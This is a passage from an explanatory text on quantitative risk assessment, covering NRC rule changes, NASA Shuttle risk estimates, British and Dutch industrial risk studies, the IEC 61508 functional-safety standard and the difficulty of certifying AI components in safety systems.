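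Along with regulation, inflation, high interest rates and poor management raised the cost of reactor projects in the 1970s and 1980s, and some of the new requirements fixed real faults, as Three Mile Island showed. The savings from faster licensing also look small beside the cost of a large plant. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) cites an NRC estimate that Part 53 could save $54 million to $68 million per applicant. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost about $35 billion together, so the savings would be less than half a percent of the cost of one reactor. They would matter much more to a company building a very small reactor. For large plants, big savings would have to come from cheaper designs and faster construction.

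The dispute over low doses of radiation is about how much benefit there is in reducing them. The NRC has assumed that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small, and has therefore required plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits. Its cost-benefit studies value an avoided dose at $5,200 per person-rem, or $520,000 per person-sievert. At a risk of 5 percent per sievert, this comes to about $10 million per fatal cancer avoided. Shielding that spares 20 workers 5 millisieverts each per year is worth $52,000 a year under this assumption, but nothing if doses that small do no harm.

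In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the requirements to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) and to manage doses with fixed thresholds instead. Under the proposal, plants could average a worker's dose over several years and, in some circumstances, ask for higher limits for the public. Assuming that low doses do less harm would also reduce the number of cancers that probabilistic risk assessments predict, so a plant's calculated risk could fall sharply without any change to the plant.

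*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, argues that the government is loosening these thresholds to supply AI companies with electricity. The companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, but a nuclear plant often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that officials will try to speed up development by weakening safety reviews. They acknowledge that the evidence on low doses of radiation is uncertain, but point out that the main international scientific bodies have considered the alternatives and still recommend assuming that risk is proportional to dose.

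Guerra and Khlaaf are partly right about the motive. Another order Trump signed the same day cites "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" as a reason to build reactors. But Congress ordered Part 53 in 2019, and before the 2025 order the commissioners had already refused to make the health objectives binding. AI better explains the hurry than the changes themselves. Guerra and Khlaaf have a stronger case when they warn that a regulator under a fixed deadline, with less independence and a smaller role for outside experts, is more likely to miss something.

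Accident statistics will not soon show whether the changes made reactors less safe. Suppose the changes raised the average core damage frequency of American reactors tenfold, from 20 to 200 per million reactor-years. With about 95 reactors in the country, the expected number of core melts over ten years would be 0.19, and the chance of seeing none would still be 83 percent. Regulators would have to watch for smaller signs, such as equipment failures, rising radiation doses and worse inspection results. Murray and Kaptur asked the NRC for baseline data on safety performance, doses and inspections, and asked what results would make it restore a requirement it had removed.

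## Risk assessment for the Space Shuttle

NASA began using fault trees in the 1960s, when nuclear engineers were only starting to use them, but soon stopped. It returned to quantitative risk assessment after the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, this time taking its methods and several of its analysts from nuclear power.

### Why NASA stopped calculating

At the start of the Apollo program, NASA accepted the idea of using risk analysis to choose mission features and comparing the results with safety benchmarks (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001). Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the chance of success was estimated at "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator thought that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. NASA's PRA guide calls a similar story a "legend", so some details may be embellished.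 Bartel says the work ended because the numbers in NASA's fault trees were too uncertain for people to be sure the method was useful.

The estimate that each Apollo attempt had a 5 percent chance of success was far too low. Astronauts landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and the crew of the seventh got home alive. If the estimate had been right, the chance of at least six successes in seven attempts would have been about 1 in 10 million. Managers were right to distrust the number, but they also came to distrust the whole method. Jones quotes the head of Apollo reliability and safety as deciding that "statistics don't count for anything".

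NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers listed the ways each part of the spacecraft could fail and assumed the worst effect. If that effect was the loss of the crew or vehicle, the part was Criticality 1, or 1R if it had a backup. Parts whose failure could end only the mission were Criticality 2 or 2R. All of these parts went on a Critical Items List. NASA's policy was not to fly with them, so each one needed a waiver, and engineers had to write a rationale for keeping it. A committee of outside experts audited this process in the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) and found that engineers used the rationales to justify the existing design and made little effort to find creative alternatives.

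The list identified parts whose failure could kill the crew, but it gave no probabilities. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues explain in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that NASA therefore could not rank the dangers reliably or add them up.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA couldn't avoid numbers entirely, because it planned to use the Shuttle to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe to Jupiter, and someone had to estimate the chance that a launch accident would scatter the plutonium. According to Jones, the first study found that solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". The Air Force complained that this had no quantitative justification and suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and used 1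 in 100,000.

On January 28, 1986, hot gas burned through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He found, as he wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

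Challenger was lost on the Shuttle program's 25th flight. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was 22 percent by the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, but only 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA had argued that booster statistics from unmanned rockets didn't apply to the Shuttle, because with astronauts aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

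Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines were just as far apart. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 failure in 10,000 flights, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, NASA's managers 1 in 100,000, and an outside consultant 1 or 2 in 100. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. From this test record, Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine runs for 500 seconds on each mission, that meant at least 1 surprise in 500 engine-missions. His estimate didn't include the known problems that engineers had yet to fix.

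Feynman was harshest about how NASA had treated warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints on several earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had never intended the rings to erode. Feynman argued that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

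Jones considers NASA's abandonment of risk analysis the fundamental cause of the accident. His argument is persuasive about the shuttle's design, since engineers who expected failures would probably not have put the crew beside the rockets with no means of escape. It is less persuasive about the decision to launch, because by 1986 NASA had risk estimates near 1 in 100 and had overridden them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose research Jones summarizes, found that managers had followed the rules and sincerely believed the erosion was acceptable. A proper PRA might not have changed their minds. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, calculate that a detailed PRA just before the accident would have shown only a fifth of the true risk, mainly because analysts would have underrated the same dangers as everybody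 else.

### Nuclear methods come to NASA

The National Research Council's committee recommended probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for large programs that put lives at risk. An appendix to its 1988 audit defines risk using Kaplan and Garrick's three questions and their table of scenarios. It calls the resulting graph "the Rasmussen curve", after the director of the Reactor Safety Study. Under the appendix's method, NASA would imagine many thousands of Shuttle flights, estimate the fraction that would end in the loss of the vehicle, and draw a probability curve showing its uncertainty about that fraction. The appendix describes NASA as having been excellent at "psychological" confidence, which it contrasts with "engineering" confidence based on evidence.

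Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) did much of the work. During the 1970s dispute over reactor risk, the company, then called Science Applications, Inc., had argued that the Reactor Safety Study's estimate was too high. After Challenger, it estimated the chance of a Shuttle accident at 1 in 78 per flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. It also wrote a Shuttle PRA in 1995, and someone from SAIC helped write the 2009 overview. In 2002 the panel that reviewed NASA's PRA of the International Space Station included Apostolakis and William Vesely, who helped write the NRC's handbook on fault trees.

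The analysts kept the event trees and fault trees but estimated loss of crew and vehicle per mission instead of core damage per year. They also had to follow the Shuttle through ascent, orbit and entry, because damage in one phase might not destroy the vehicle until a later one. In a version of the assessment that NASA presented in 2006, nearly 90 percent of the risk began during ascent or in orbit, but more than two-thirds of the losses would happen during entry. Astronauts therefore often had days to find and repair the damage.

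An early study, by M. V. Frank in 1989, covered only the auxiliary power units, which drive the hydraulics that move the Shuttle's control surfaces. According to Apostolakis, engineers using the traditional method had identified 313 failure scenarios and put 106 on the critical list. Frank found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99 percent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of them were not on the list. The other 88 scenarios on the list therefore contributed at most 1 percent of that probability.

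The 99 percent is an estimate, and nobody could check it against a record of lost Shuttles. But the study also showed the importance of common-cause failures, and there was already some evidence for that. In 1983 leaking fuel set two of Columbia's three power units on fire as it landed. Assessing one part at a time, and noting that it has two backups, does not account well for such a case.

### Comparing the estimates with the record

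| Year | Source of estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Contractor, using engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Another contractor, using more failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1986 | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1986 | Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| 1988 | NASA officials, as flights resumed | 1 in 50 |
| 1995 | SAIC's PRA | 1 in 131 (range 1 in 76 to 1 in 230) |
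| 1998 | NASA officials | 1 in 254 |
| 2009 | NASA's full PRA | 1 in 85 (range 1 in 59 to 1 in 123) |
| 1981–2011 | *Actual record* | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |

NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the wing, and hot gas entered the hole during reentry. Critics said that NASA's risk analysts couldn't estimate the risk correctly. Apostolakis replied that the 1995 estimate was of the right order of magnitude, which was good for a first attempt.

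He was right about that, but two accidents are a weak test. Two losses in 135 flights give a 90 percent confidence interval of about 1 in 20 to 1 in 380 for the risk per flight, assuming it was constant. The record rules out 1 in 100,000 but is consistent with both 1 in 80 and 1 in 250. The analysts of 1995 already knew about Challenger, so only the later flights test their forecast. One of those nearly 70 flights was lost, and an estimate of 1 in 131 implies a 40 percent chance of at least one loss. The study covered only the engines, the boosters and three of the orbiter's systems, so its total should have been below the true risk.

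Hamlin and colleagues reported in 2009 that their estimate of 1 in 85 agreed well with the 1-in-65 record to date. The agreement is weak evidence that their model was accurate, because they built it after the Challenger and Columbia accidents and included what NASA had learned from them. They were also estimating the risk of the Shuttle as it flew in 2009, when crews could inspect and repair the heat shield, whereas the record is an average over 28 years in which the vehicle changed.

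NASA later used the latest risk model to estimate the risk of earlier flights (Hamlin 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). The risk fell almost tenfold overall, but it hardly improved over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. Most of the later improvement followed the two accidents. Newspaper coverage quoted by collectSPACE gave the chance of disaster as 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. (Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight.) At the newspaper's rates, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and the chance of losing no more than one was about 25 percent. NASA may have been lucky, or analysts who knew how both vehicles were lost may have set the early risk too high.

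The recalculation also showed that risk could rise unnoticed. To comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues show that the total risk jumped by about 80 percent at a flight in December 1998. According to The New York Times (2005), NASA's official estimate reached its most optimistic, 1 in 254, that same year.

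### Did NASA come to accept risk assessment?

In 2003 Apostolakis placed NASA in the first of his three phases of accepting probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which safety engineers are still skeptical of it. The second phase begins when they act on dangers that PRA reveals, and the third when they relax old rules because of it. He considered NASA's use of its risk numbers the important question, and wrote that the agency had done "very little, if anything" with them.

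Safie and Fuller, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, say that groups across the agency had used quantitative methods extensively since Challenger. Both accounts could be true, because Safie and Fuller's examples are mostly decisions about particular parts, such as inspections and upgrades, while Apostolakis was asking whether the overall risk estimate affected what NASA considered safe enough to fly.

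According to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, NASA managers first used the Shuttle's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to judge proposed upgrades. After the Columbia accident, they began to consult it in flight readiness reviews, in decisions during missions and in deciding whether to fly a repair mission to the Hubble Space Telescope. By 2009, small meteoroids and orbital debris ranked as the greatest danger in the model, at 1 in 277 per flight.

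The Shuttle program shows little sign of the third phase. NASA still required failure modes and effects analysis when it wrote its PRA guide, and it still requires crewed spacecraft to tolerate failures. The Hubble decision comes closest, but NASA accepted the risk of a single mission, with another Shuttle ready for a rescue, and did not drop a safety rule. NASA also had less reason than a power company to seek looser rules. A plant owner can save money by persuading the NRC that a requirement is unnecessary, whereas no outside regulator oversaw the Shuttle.

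NASA's early history with risk analysis doesn't fit the three phases, since the agency was interested in it before becoming skeptical. NASA twice began to take PRA more seriously, each time just after losing a crew.

### Thresholds, goals and a margin for the unknown

In 2011 NASA's administrator set numerical limits on the risk of losing a crew on flights to the International Space Station. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) explains how such limits work. The threshold is the highest risk NASA will tolerate on a new spacecraft's first flights, and the goal is the lower risk it should reach with experience. Besides meeting these limits, the spacecraft must be "as safe as reasonably practicable", which means NASA should keep improving it until a further gain in safety would require a disproportionate sacrifice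 in cost, schedule or performance.

The limits apply to the actual risk, but a PRA covers only the scenarios its analysts thought of and understood. Dezfuli and colleagues therefore propose subtracting a margin from the limit to account for the rest. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100 and unknown or underestimated dangers add three times as much risk as the PRA calculates (both figures are illustrative). The calculated risk must then be no higher than 1 in 400.

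The margin is difficult to choose. Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28 percent of early launches failed across 19 launch systems, compared with 7 percent over the long run. They estimate that the total early risk ranged from about equal to the known risk, for the American Delta, to ten times as large, for the Soviet Soyuz family. Delta did well because its engineers had already found many of the faults in an older rocket, Thor. With a range that wide, a manager could defend almost any margin. The proposal by Dezfuli and colleagues would bar the organization building the spacecraft from choosing its own margin and require the level of management above it to justify the figure.

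In *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) argue that comparing one estimate with one limit is still "too simplistic". In 2020, for example, NASA estimated a 1-in-276 chance of losing the crew on the first piloted flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon, against a requirement of 1 in 270. The spacecraft passed by about 2 percent, although even the 2009 Shuttle estimate, made after more than 120 flights, had an uncertainty range of a factor of two. SpaceX would need about 800 flights in a row without losing a crew to demonstrate 1 in 270 with 95 percent confidence from flights alone.

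Youngblood and Dezfuli also point out that a target influences the analysis, because analysts have limited time and tend to stop refining a model once its result looks good enough. When American nuclear plants searched for their own weaknesses after 1988, they had no official target to meet, yet most reported a core damage frequency comfortably below the figure they thought the NRC wanted. A new machine can be expected to match a low failure rate taken from past experience only if its design, testing and maintenance are equally good.

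In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely offer a more reassuring explanation for the failures of new rockets. They say a PRA typically describes a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have removed many of the early faults. Youngblood and Dezfuli call this "a hope, rather than an insight", because engineers may never find some faults and may introduce new ones when they fix others.

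The proposal would keep the targets, which express how much risk a mission is worth and how rigorous its analysis should be. But designers would start from the target and work backward, asking how reliable each system must be and how to confirm it. The decision-maker would then judge all the evidence together, including its gaps. This leaves a good deal to judgment, which NASA's managers were also relying on when they launched Challenger in 1986. A fixed limit at least gives engineers something definite to point to when they object. The best safeguard in the proposal may be the rule that engineers must investigate every surprise in testing or flight, even a harmless one. O-ring erosion and foam strikes had both happened on flights before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and NASA could have investigated them properly without knowing the total risk.

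## Programmable electronics and the IEC 61508 standard

Chemical companies and their regulators began to borrow from reactor safety in the 1970s, after a series of explosions. Engineers later applied some of the same ideas to the electronics that shut down boilers, stop trains and cut power to dangerous machines. Designers of these systems now often follow IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998, or a standard derived from it.

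### Canvey Island and Rijnmond

Canvey Island lies in the Thames estuary, beside a cluster of oil and gas installations. About 33,000 people lived there, according to *Canvey*, a study of how they reacted to the danger. In 1973 a company got permission to build another refinery on the island. After a public inquiry into whether to revoke the permission, ministers asked for a study of the risks from all the installations, as the employment secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1978). The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assigned the study to the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, so reactor analysts did most of the work. The employment secretary thought the study was probably the first of its kind in the world.

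*Respective Risks of Different Energy Sources*, an article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the estimated risk of death for an individual on the island:

| Plants | Before improvements | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 530 | 130 |
| Existing and proposed | 920 | 140 |

*Deaths per million people per year.*

By these figures, fixing the existing plants would reduce the risk far more than refusing the new ones. The regulator concluded that all the new plants could go ahead if the owners made the improvements. But the estimates were as hard to check as those for reactors. If the yearly risk of 530 in a million applied to every islander, deaths would average 17 a year, but they would come in rare disasters.

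The Dutch followed with a study of Rijnmond, the industrial area between Rotterdam and the sea, where about a million people lived. The Rijnmond Public Authority hired the consulting firm Cremer and Warner to assess six installations. *Development of Low-Cost Risk Analysis Methods for Process Plant* (Cox and Comer, 1982) reports that the firm tried to identify every way each installation could fail, and used complicated fault trees for some of them. The authority also commissioned a second opinion, *Review of Specific Calculation Methods for the Rijnmond Safety Study*, which agreed with most of the firm's models.

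The results were nevertheless unwelcome. Ale (2014) recalls in *Better science does not make decisions easier* that the potential for disaster seemed high even compared with the risk of floods, and that the results for large accidents stayed secret for about five years.

Reactor analysts had less direct influence on the Rijnmond study than on Canvey. Ale credits the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 with showing chemical engineers how to organize such an analysis. The curve of frequency against deaths that both countries used came from F. R. Farmer, a British reactor safety engineer. The UK Atomic Energy Authority also ran a service through which oil and chemical companies shared failure data, according to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*. But the Dutch already had their own tradition of setting the height of dikes by the probability that the sea would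 overtop them, which began after a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953. Chemical engineers also had to work out for themselves how clouds of vapor explode and how heavy gases spread, because reactor models helped little with either.

The failure data were the weakest part. Ale admits that some basic frequencies were "the result of an afternoon negotiation between experts", and that people later forgot the conditions attached to them. One failure frequency for pressure vessels was based on vessels that did not vibrate. Companies that reduced vibration later claimed a lower frequency, even though the original figure already excluded vibration.

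Even so, regulators found the approach useful. Nussey, Pantony and Smallwood (1992), in *Health and Safety Executive's Risk Assessment Tool RISKAT*, say that the Canvey assessments were expensive but helped people avoid sterile arguments about the worst imaginable accident. British and Dutch officials later had computer programs written to make such assessments cheaper.

### Tolerable risk

Britain's approach to deciding whether an estimated risk was too high came from nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. It published them in 1988 and, after another reactor inquiry, revised them in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

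In this scheme, tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit while still looking for ways to reduce it, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is. The scheme therefore has an upper limit, above which an activity must stop in all but exceptional circumstances, and a lower limit, below which nobody needs to spend more on safety.

| Yearly risk of death | Meaning |
|---|---|
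| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public, from any large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear plant |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |

The limit for workers was about the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. The limit for the public was ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. By this standard, the risk estimated for Canvey in 1978 was too high even after the improvements.

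Between the limit and the broadly acceptable level, the owner must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The owner has to pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a plant exposes each of 2,000 neighbors to a yearly risk of 2 in 100,000, and a new valve would halve it. *The figures are illustrative.* The valve would prevent

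2,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.02 deaths per year

or 0.4 deaths over 20 years. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a valve that cost £1.5 million, but under ALARP the owner would probably have to buy it, because a cost of less than twice the benefit is hardly gross disproportion. The closer a risk is to the limit, the more the owner has to spend.

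The American safety goals of 1986 set a much lower numerical limit on risk, about 1 in 2 million per year for early death near a reactor. But they were goals for the industry, while the British duty applies to each owner and continues after the plant meets the limit.

The regulator also needed a way to judge how much risk from reactor accidents that kill many people at once was tolerable. It used the risk from the petrochemical complex at Canvey, which reactor analysts had assessed. After improvements there, it put the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 per year. It calculated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would have a similar chance of killing some hundreds of people. This comparison is a weak argument for the reactors, because the islanders had never agreed to their own risk. The Health and Safety Executive itself described such risks as ones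 we have "little choice but to accept", and suggested that society might reasonably demand less risk from nuclear power, where it has a choice.

### What was new about computers

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. An earlier model had contained one of the same software faults, but its mechanical and electrical safeguards prevented harm. The manufacturer left those safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

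Chemical companies had been more cautious. They had long used computers to run their plants but relied on relief valves and electrical relays to protect them. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995), a paper by an engineer at the British regulator, shows that this was changing. Computers can test critical parts far more often than people can, and they give operators better information. But a relay can fail in only a few ways, while a program can have too many combinations of inputs to test them all.

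Engineers distinguish random failures, such as a worn-out valve, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or maintenance. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) handles random failures well. Installing a second valve also helps protect against random failures, but a second copy of a faulty program will fail in the same way at the same time. Using programs written by separate teams gives less protection than one might hope, because experiments have found that programmers tend to make similar mistakes.

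The British regulator studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced each to the stage of work where its main cause arose.

| Stage | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Brazendale warned that the sample was too small to be statistically significant, though studies of software had reached similar conclusions. If the specification is wrong, testing the finished system against it will not reveal the mistake.

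The regulator had issued a booklet on microprocessors in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987, and the response convinced it that industry wanted a general standard. One of its engineers, Ron Bell, chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Bloomfield and Bishop, two British safety consultants, write that the nuclear industry strongly influenced how engineers came to assure safety-related software. From the late 1970s, a European group wrote guidelines that went into IEC 880, the standard for reactor software. IEC 61508 also had other sources, and Brazendale noted its similarity to German and American standards for industrial controls.

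### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

A company using IEC 61508 starts with a hazard analysis, which identifies what could go wrong and how often. It then sets a target for tolerable risk. If the plant does not meet the target, the company specifies a safety function, an action to prevent the accident or limit the harm. In an example from an IEC overview (2022), a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

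The company also decides how reliably the function must work, which determines its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the level depends on the probability that the function will fail when needed. For a function that works continuously or often, such as a limit on a machine's speed, it depends on the rate of dangerous failures.

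| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

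Here is an illustrative example. The control system of a chemical reactor fails about once in 10 years and lets the pressure rise. A mechanical relief valve should release it, but fails once in 100 times. If the vessel bursts, it will kill a worker who is nearby a fifth of the time. Without any further protection, the worker's risk is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0002 per year

or 1 in 5,000. The company will tolerate 1 in 100,000 from this hazard, since the worker faces others too. It therefore adds an automatic shutdown, which may fail with a probability of at most

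0.00001 ÷ 0.0002 = 0.05

That is a risk reduction factor of 20, which falls in SIL 1. Without the relief valve, the shutdown would need to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, which falls in SIL 3.

The engineers then check whether the hardware meets the company's target. Suppose the sensor, controller and shutdown valve together develop a hidden dangerous fault 0.041 times a year. If the company tests them annually, a fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the probability of failure is about 0.041 × 0.5, or 0.02, and the design passes. If it tests them every three years, the probability rises to 0.06, which is still within the range for SIL 1 but too high for the company's target.

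Common-cause failures, such as a sticky residue that blocks both the relief valve and the pressure sensor, would make the true risk higher. Under the draft standard, as Brazendale describes it, designers could combine the levels of two electronic protection systems only if the systems measured different things, used different technologies and shared no maintenance procedures, among other conditions. Otherwise they had to analyze the shared causes.

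The company chooses the target itself, subject to the law. If it had chosen 1 in a million, the same shutdown would have needed SIL 2. Brazendale explains that the standard leaves this choice open because the appropriate level of safety is a legal question.

The standard leaves software out of the calculation and instead sets out development practices that become more demanding at each level. Developers at every level must write down what the software has to do, trace each requirement through to a test and control every later change. The 2010 edition strongly recommends tests that exercise every statement in the program from SIL 2 upward, and every branch from SIL 3. Developers must justify leaving out any strongly recommended technique.

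### How the standard spread

The IEC designated IEC 61508 a basic safety publication, so other IEC committees must build on it when they write standards for particular products or industries. They have done so for process plants (IEC 61511), machinery (IEC 62061) and nuclear plants (IEC 61513). The nuclear standard keeps that industry's own safety categories instead of SILs.

The IEC's rule does not bind other organizations, but some followed its example. European railway standards use the same four levels. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a version for cars, ISO 26262, in 2011. Its grades, from A to D, depend on how severe an accident would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could avoid it. Carmakers needed that last factor because shutting a car down does not always make it safe.

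Customers and regulators also helped the standard spread. A company that makes a sensor to IEC 61508 can sell it to many industries. Regulators treat the standard as evidence of good practice, so even where no law requires it, a British company that ignores it may have trouble showing that it has met its legal duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable.

Committees that have never dealt with one another also need to use words in the same way, so ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives them shared definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people, property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The guide leaves each committee to decide what risk is tolerable in its field, in light of society's current values.

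Guide 51 treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" risk as synonyms, whereas the British regulator had distinguished them so that owners would keep trying to reduce a risk that people merely tolerated. A company that works only from the definitions could stop reducing a risk as soon as it reached its target.

### Can software have a failure rate?

Many software engineers object that the numbers in the SIL table make no sense for programs, because software does not wear out. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, it normally does the same thing every time, so a fault is either there or not.

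This objection is overstated. The conditions that trigger a fault occur unpredictably, so a program can have a probability of failure in a particular use, though that probability may be completely different in another use. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for the program to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way.

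Measuring the probability of failure is harder. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program fails no more than once in 10,000 emergencies, engineers would have to run about 30,000 realistic test emergencies without a failure. In 1992 the Health and Safety Executive considered 1 in 10,000 the lowest failure rate that anyone could justifiably claim for reactor software. For software in continuous use at SIL 4, engineers would need about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, of operation without a failure. They could run many copies at once, but might have to start again if the program changed.

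Defenders of the standard reply that the levels prescribe rigor and do not measure software reliability. In its overview, the IEC attributes the idea of SILs to the importance of systematic failures, which nobody could calculate. A designer has to take more care to meet SIL 3 than SIL 1, which is sensible even if nobody can say how many failures the extra care prevents.

The reply justifies the practices but not the failure probabilities assigned to them. If a developer follows the practices for SIL 3, an analyst may enter a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 into a PRA, although nobody has measured it. There is little evidence that each step up in rigor makes software ten times more reliable. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, a lecture on how regulators certify software, Thomas (2017) asks whether such standards are based on sound computer science. He compares them with a US National Academies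 report that recommended direct evidence that a system has the properties it needs, since following a good process does not guarantee them. Mathematical proof can provide some of that evidence, but it shows only that the program matches its specification, and the specification was the most common source of problems in the British sample.

Nuclear engineers have not solved the problem either. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, still in development, that estimates a program's failure probability from the mistakes its developers were likely to make and the quality of their reviews. The method makes the assumptions visible, but the results still depend on estimates of human error.

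British reactor designers took the more practical approach of backing up the computer that shuts down the reactor with a simpler system of conventional electronics. If each system fails once in 1,000 emergencies, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million emergencies, so designers don't have to claim that the software is nearly perfect.

### The third edition and AI

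A third edition of IEC 61508 was nearly finished at the end of 2026. Voting on the general part closed on November 13 (IEC, 2026), as did voting on the hardware and software parts. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new edition partly addresses the dispute over numbers. It more clearly separates the SIL a function needs from the "systematic capability" of its components, a grade of how well the developers guarded against design faults. The IEC (2026) has also added requirements to the software part, covering the reuse of existing software, programming tools and retesting after changes.

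The third edition clarifies how AI fits into the standard's scope but mostly refers readers to guidance elsewhere. The main guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report with no binding requirements. The report classifies AI by how it is used and by how well existing methods can assure its safety. Engineers can develop some simple AI components under existing safety standards. Others need additional measures, such as monitoring while they run, and there are no known adequate methods for a third class. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification intended to turn this guidance into requirements.

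AI makes the old difficulty worse because its developers often cannot write a complete specification. A neural network that recognizes people near a machine learns from examples, and no one can list every way a person might look. Good test results can also mislead. An AI that fails 6 percent of the time in tests is within the numerical range for SIL 1, but it may fail in most real emergencies if its mistakes cluster in unusual situations.

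Bye (2026) concludes in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear plants, that emergency shutdown systems do not seem ready for AI. He is more open to AI in ordinary control, such as keeping a tank at the right level, if engineers limit what it can do and a conventional system can step in. The claim of safety would then rest on the conventional system, as it did with the British backup. This works where a simple device can detect the danger, as a pressure switch can in a chemical plant. It is much harder for a driverless car, because no simple device can reliably recognize a pedestrian.

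## Risk estimates for high-containment pathogen laboratories

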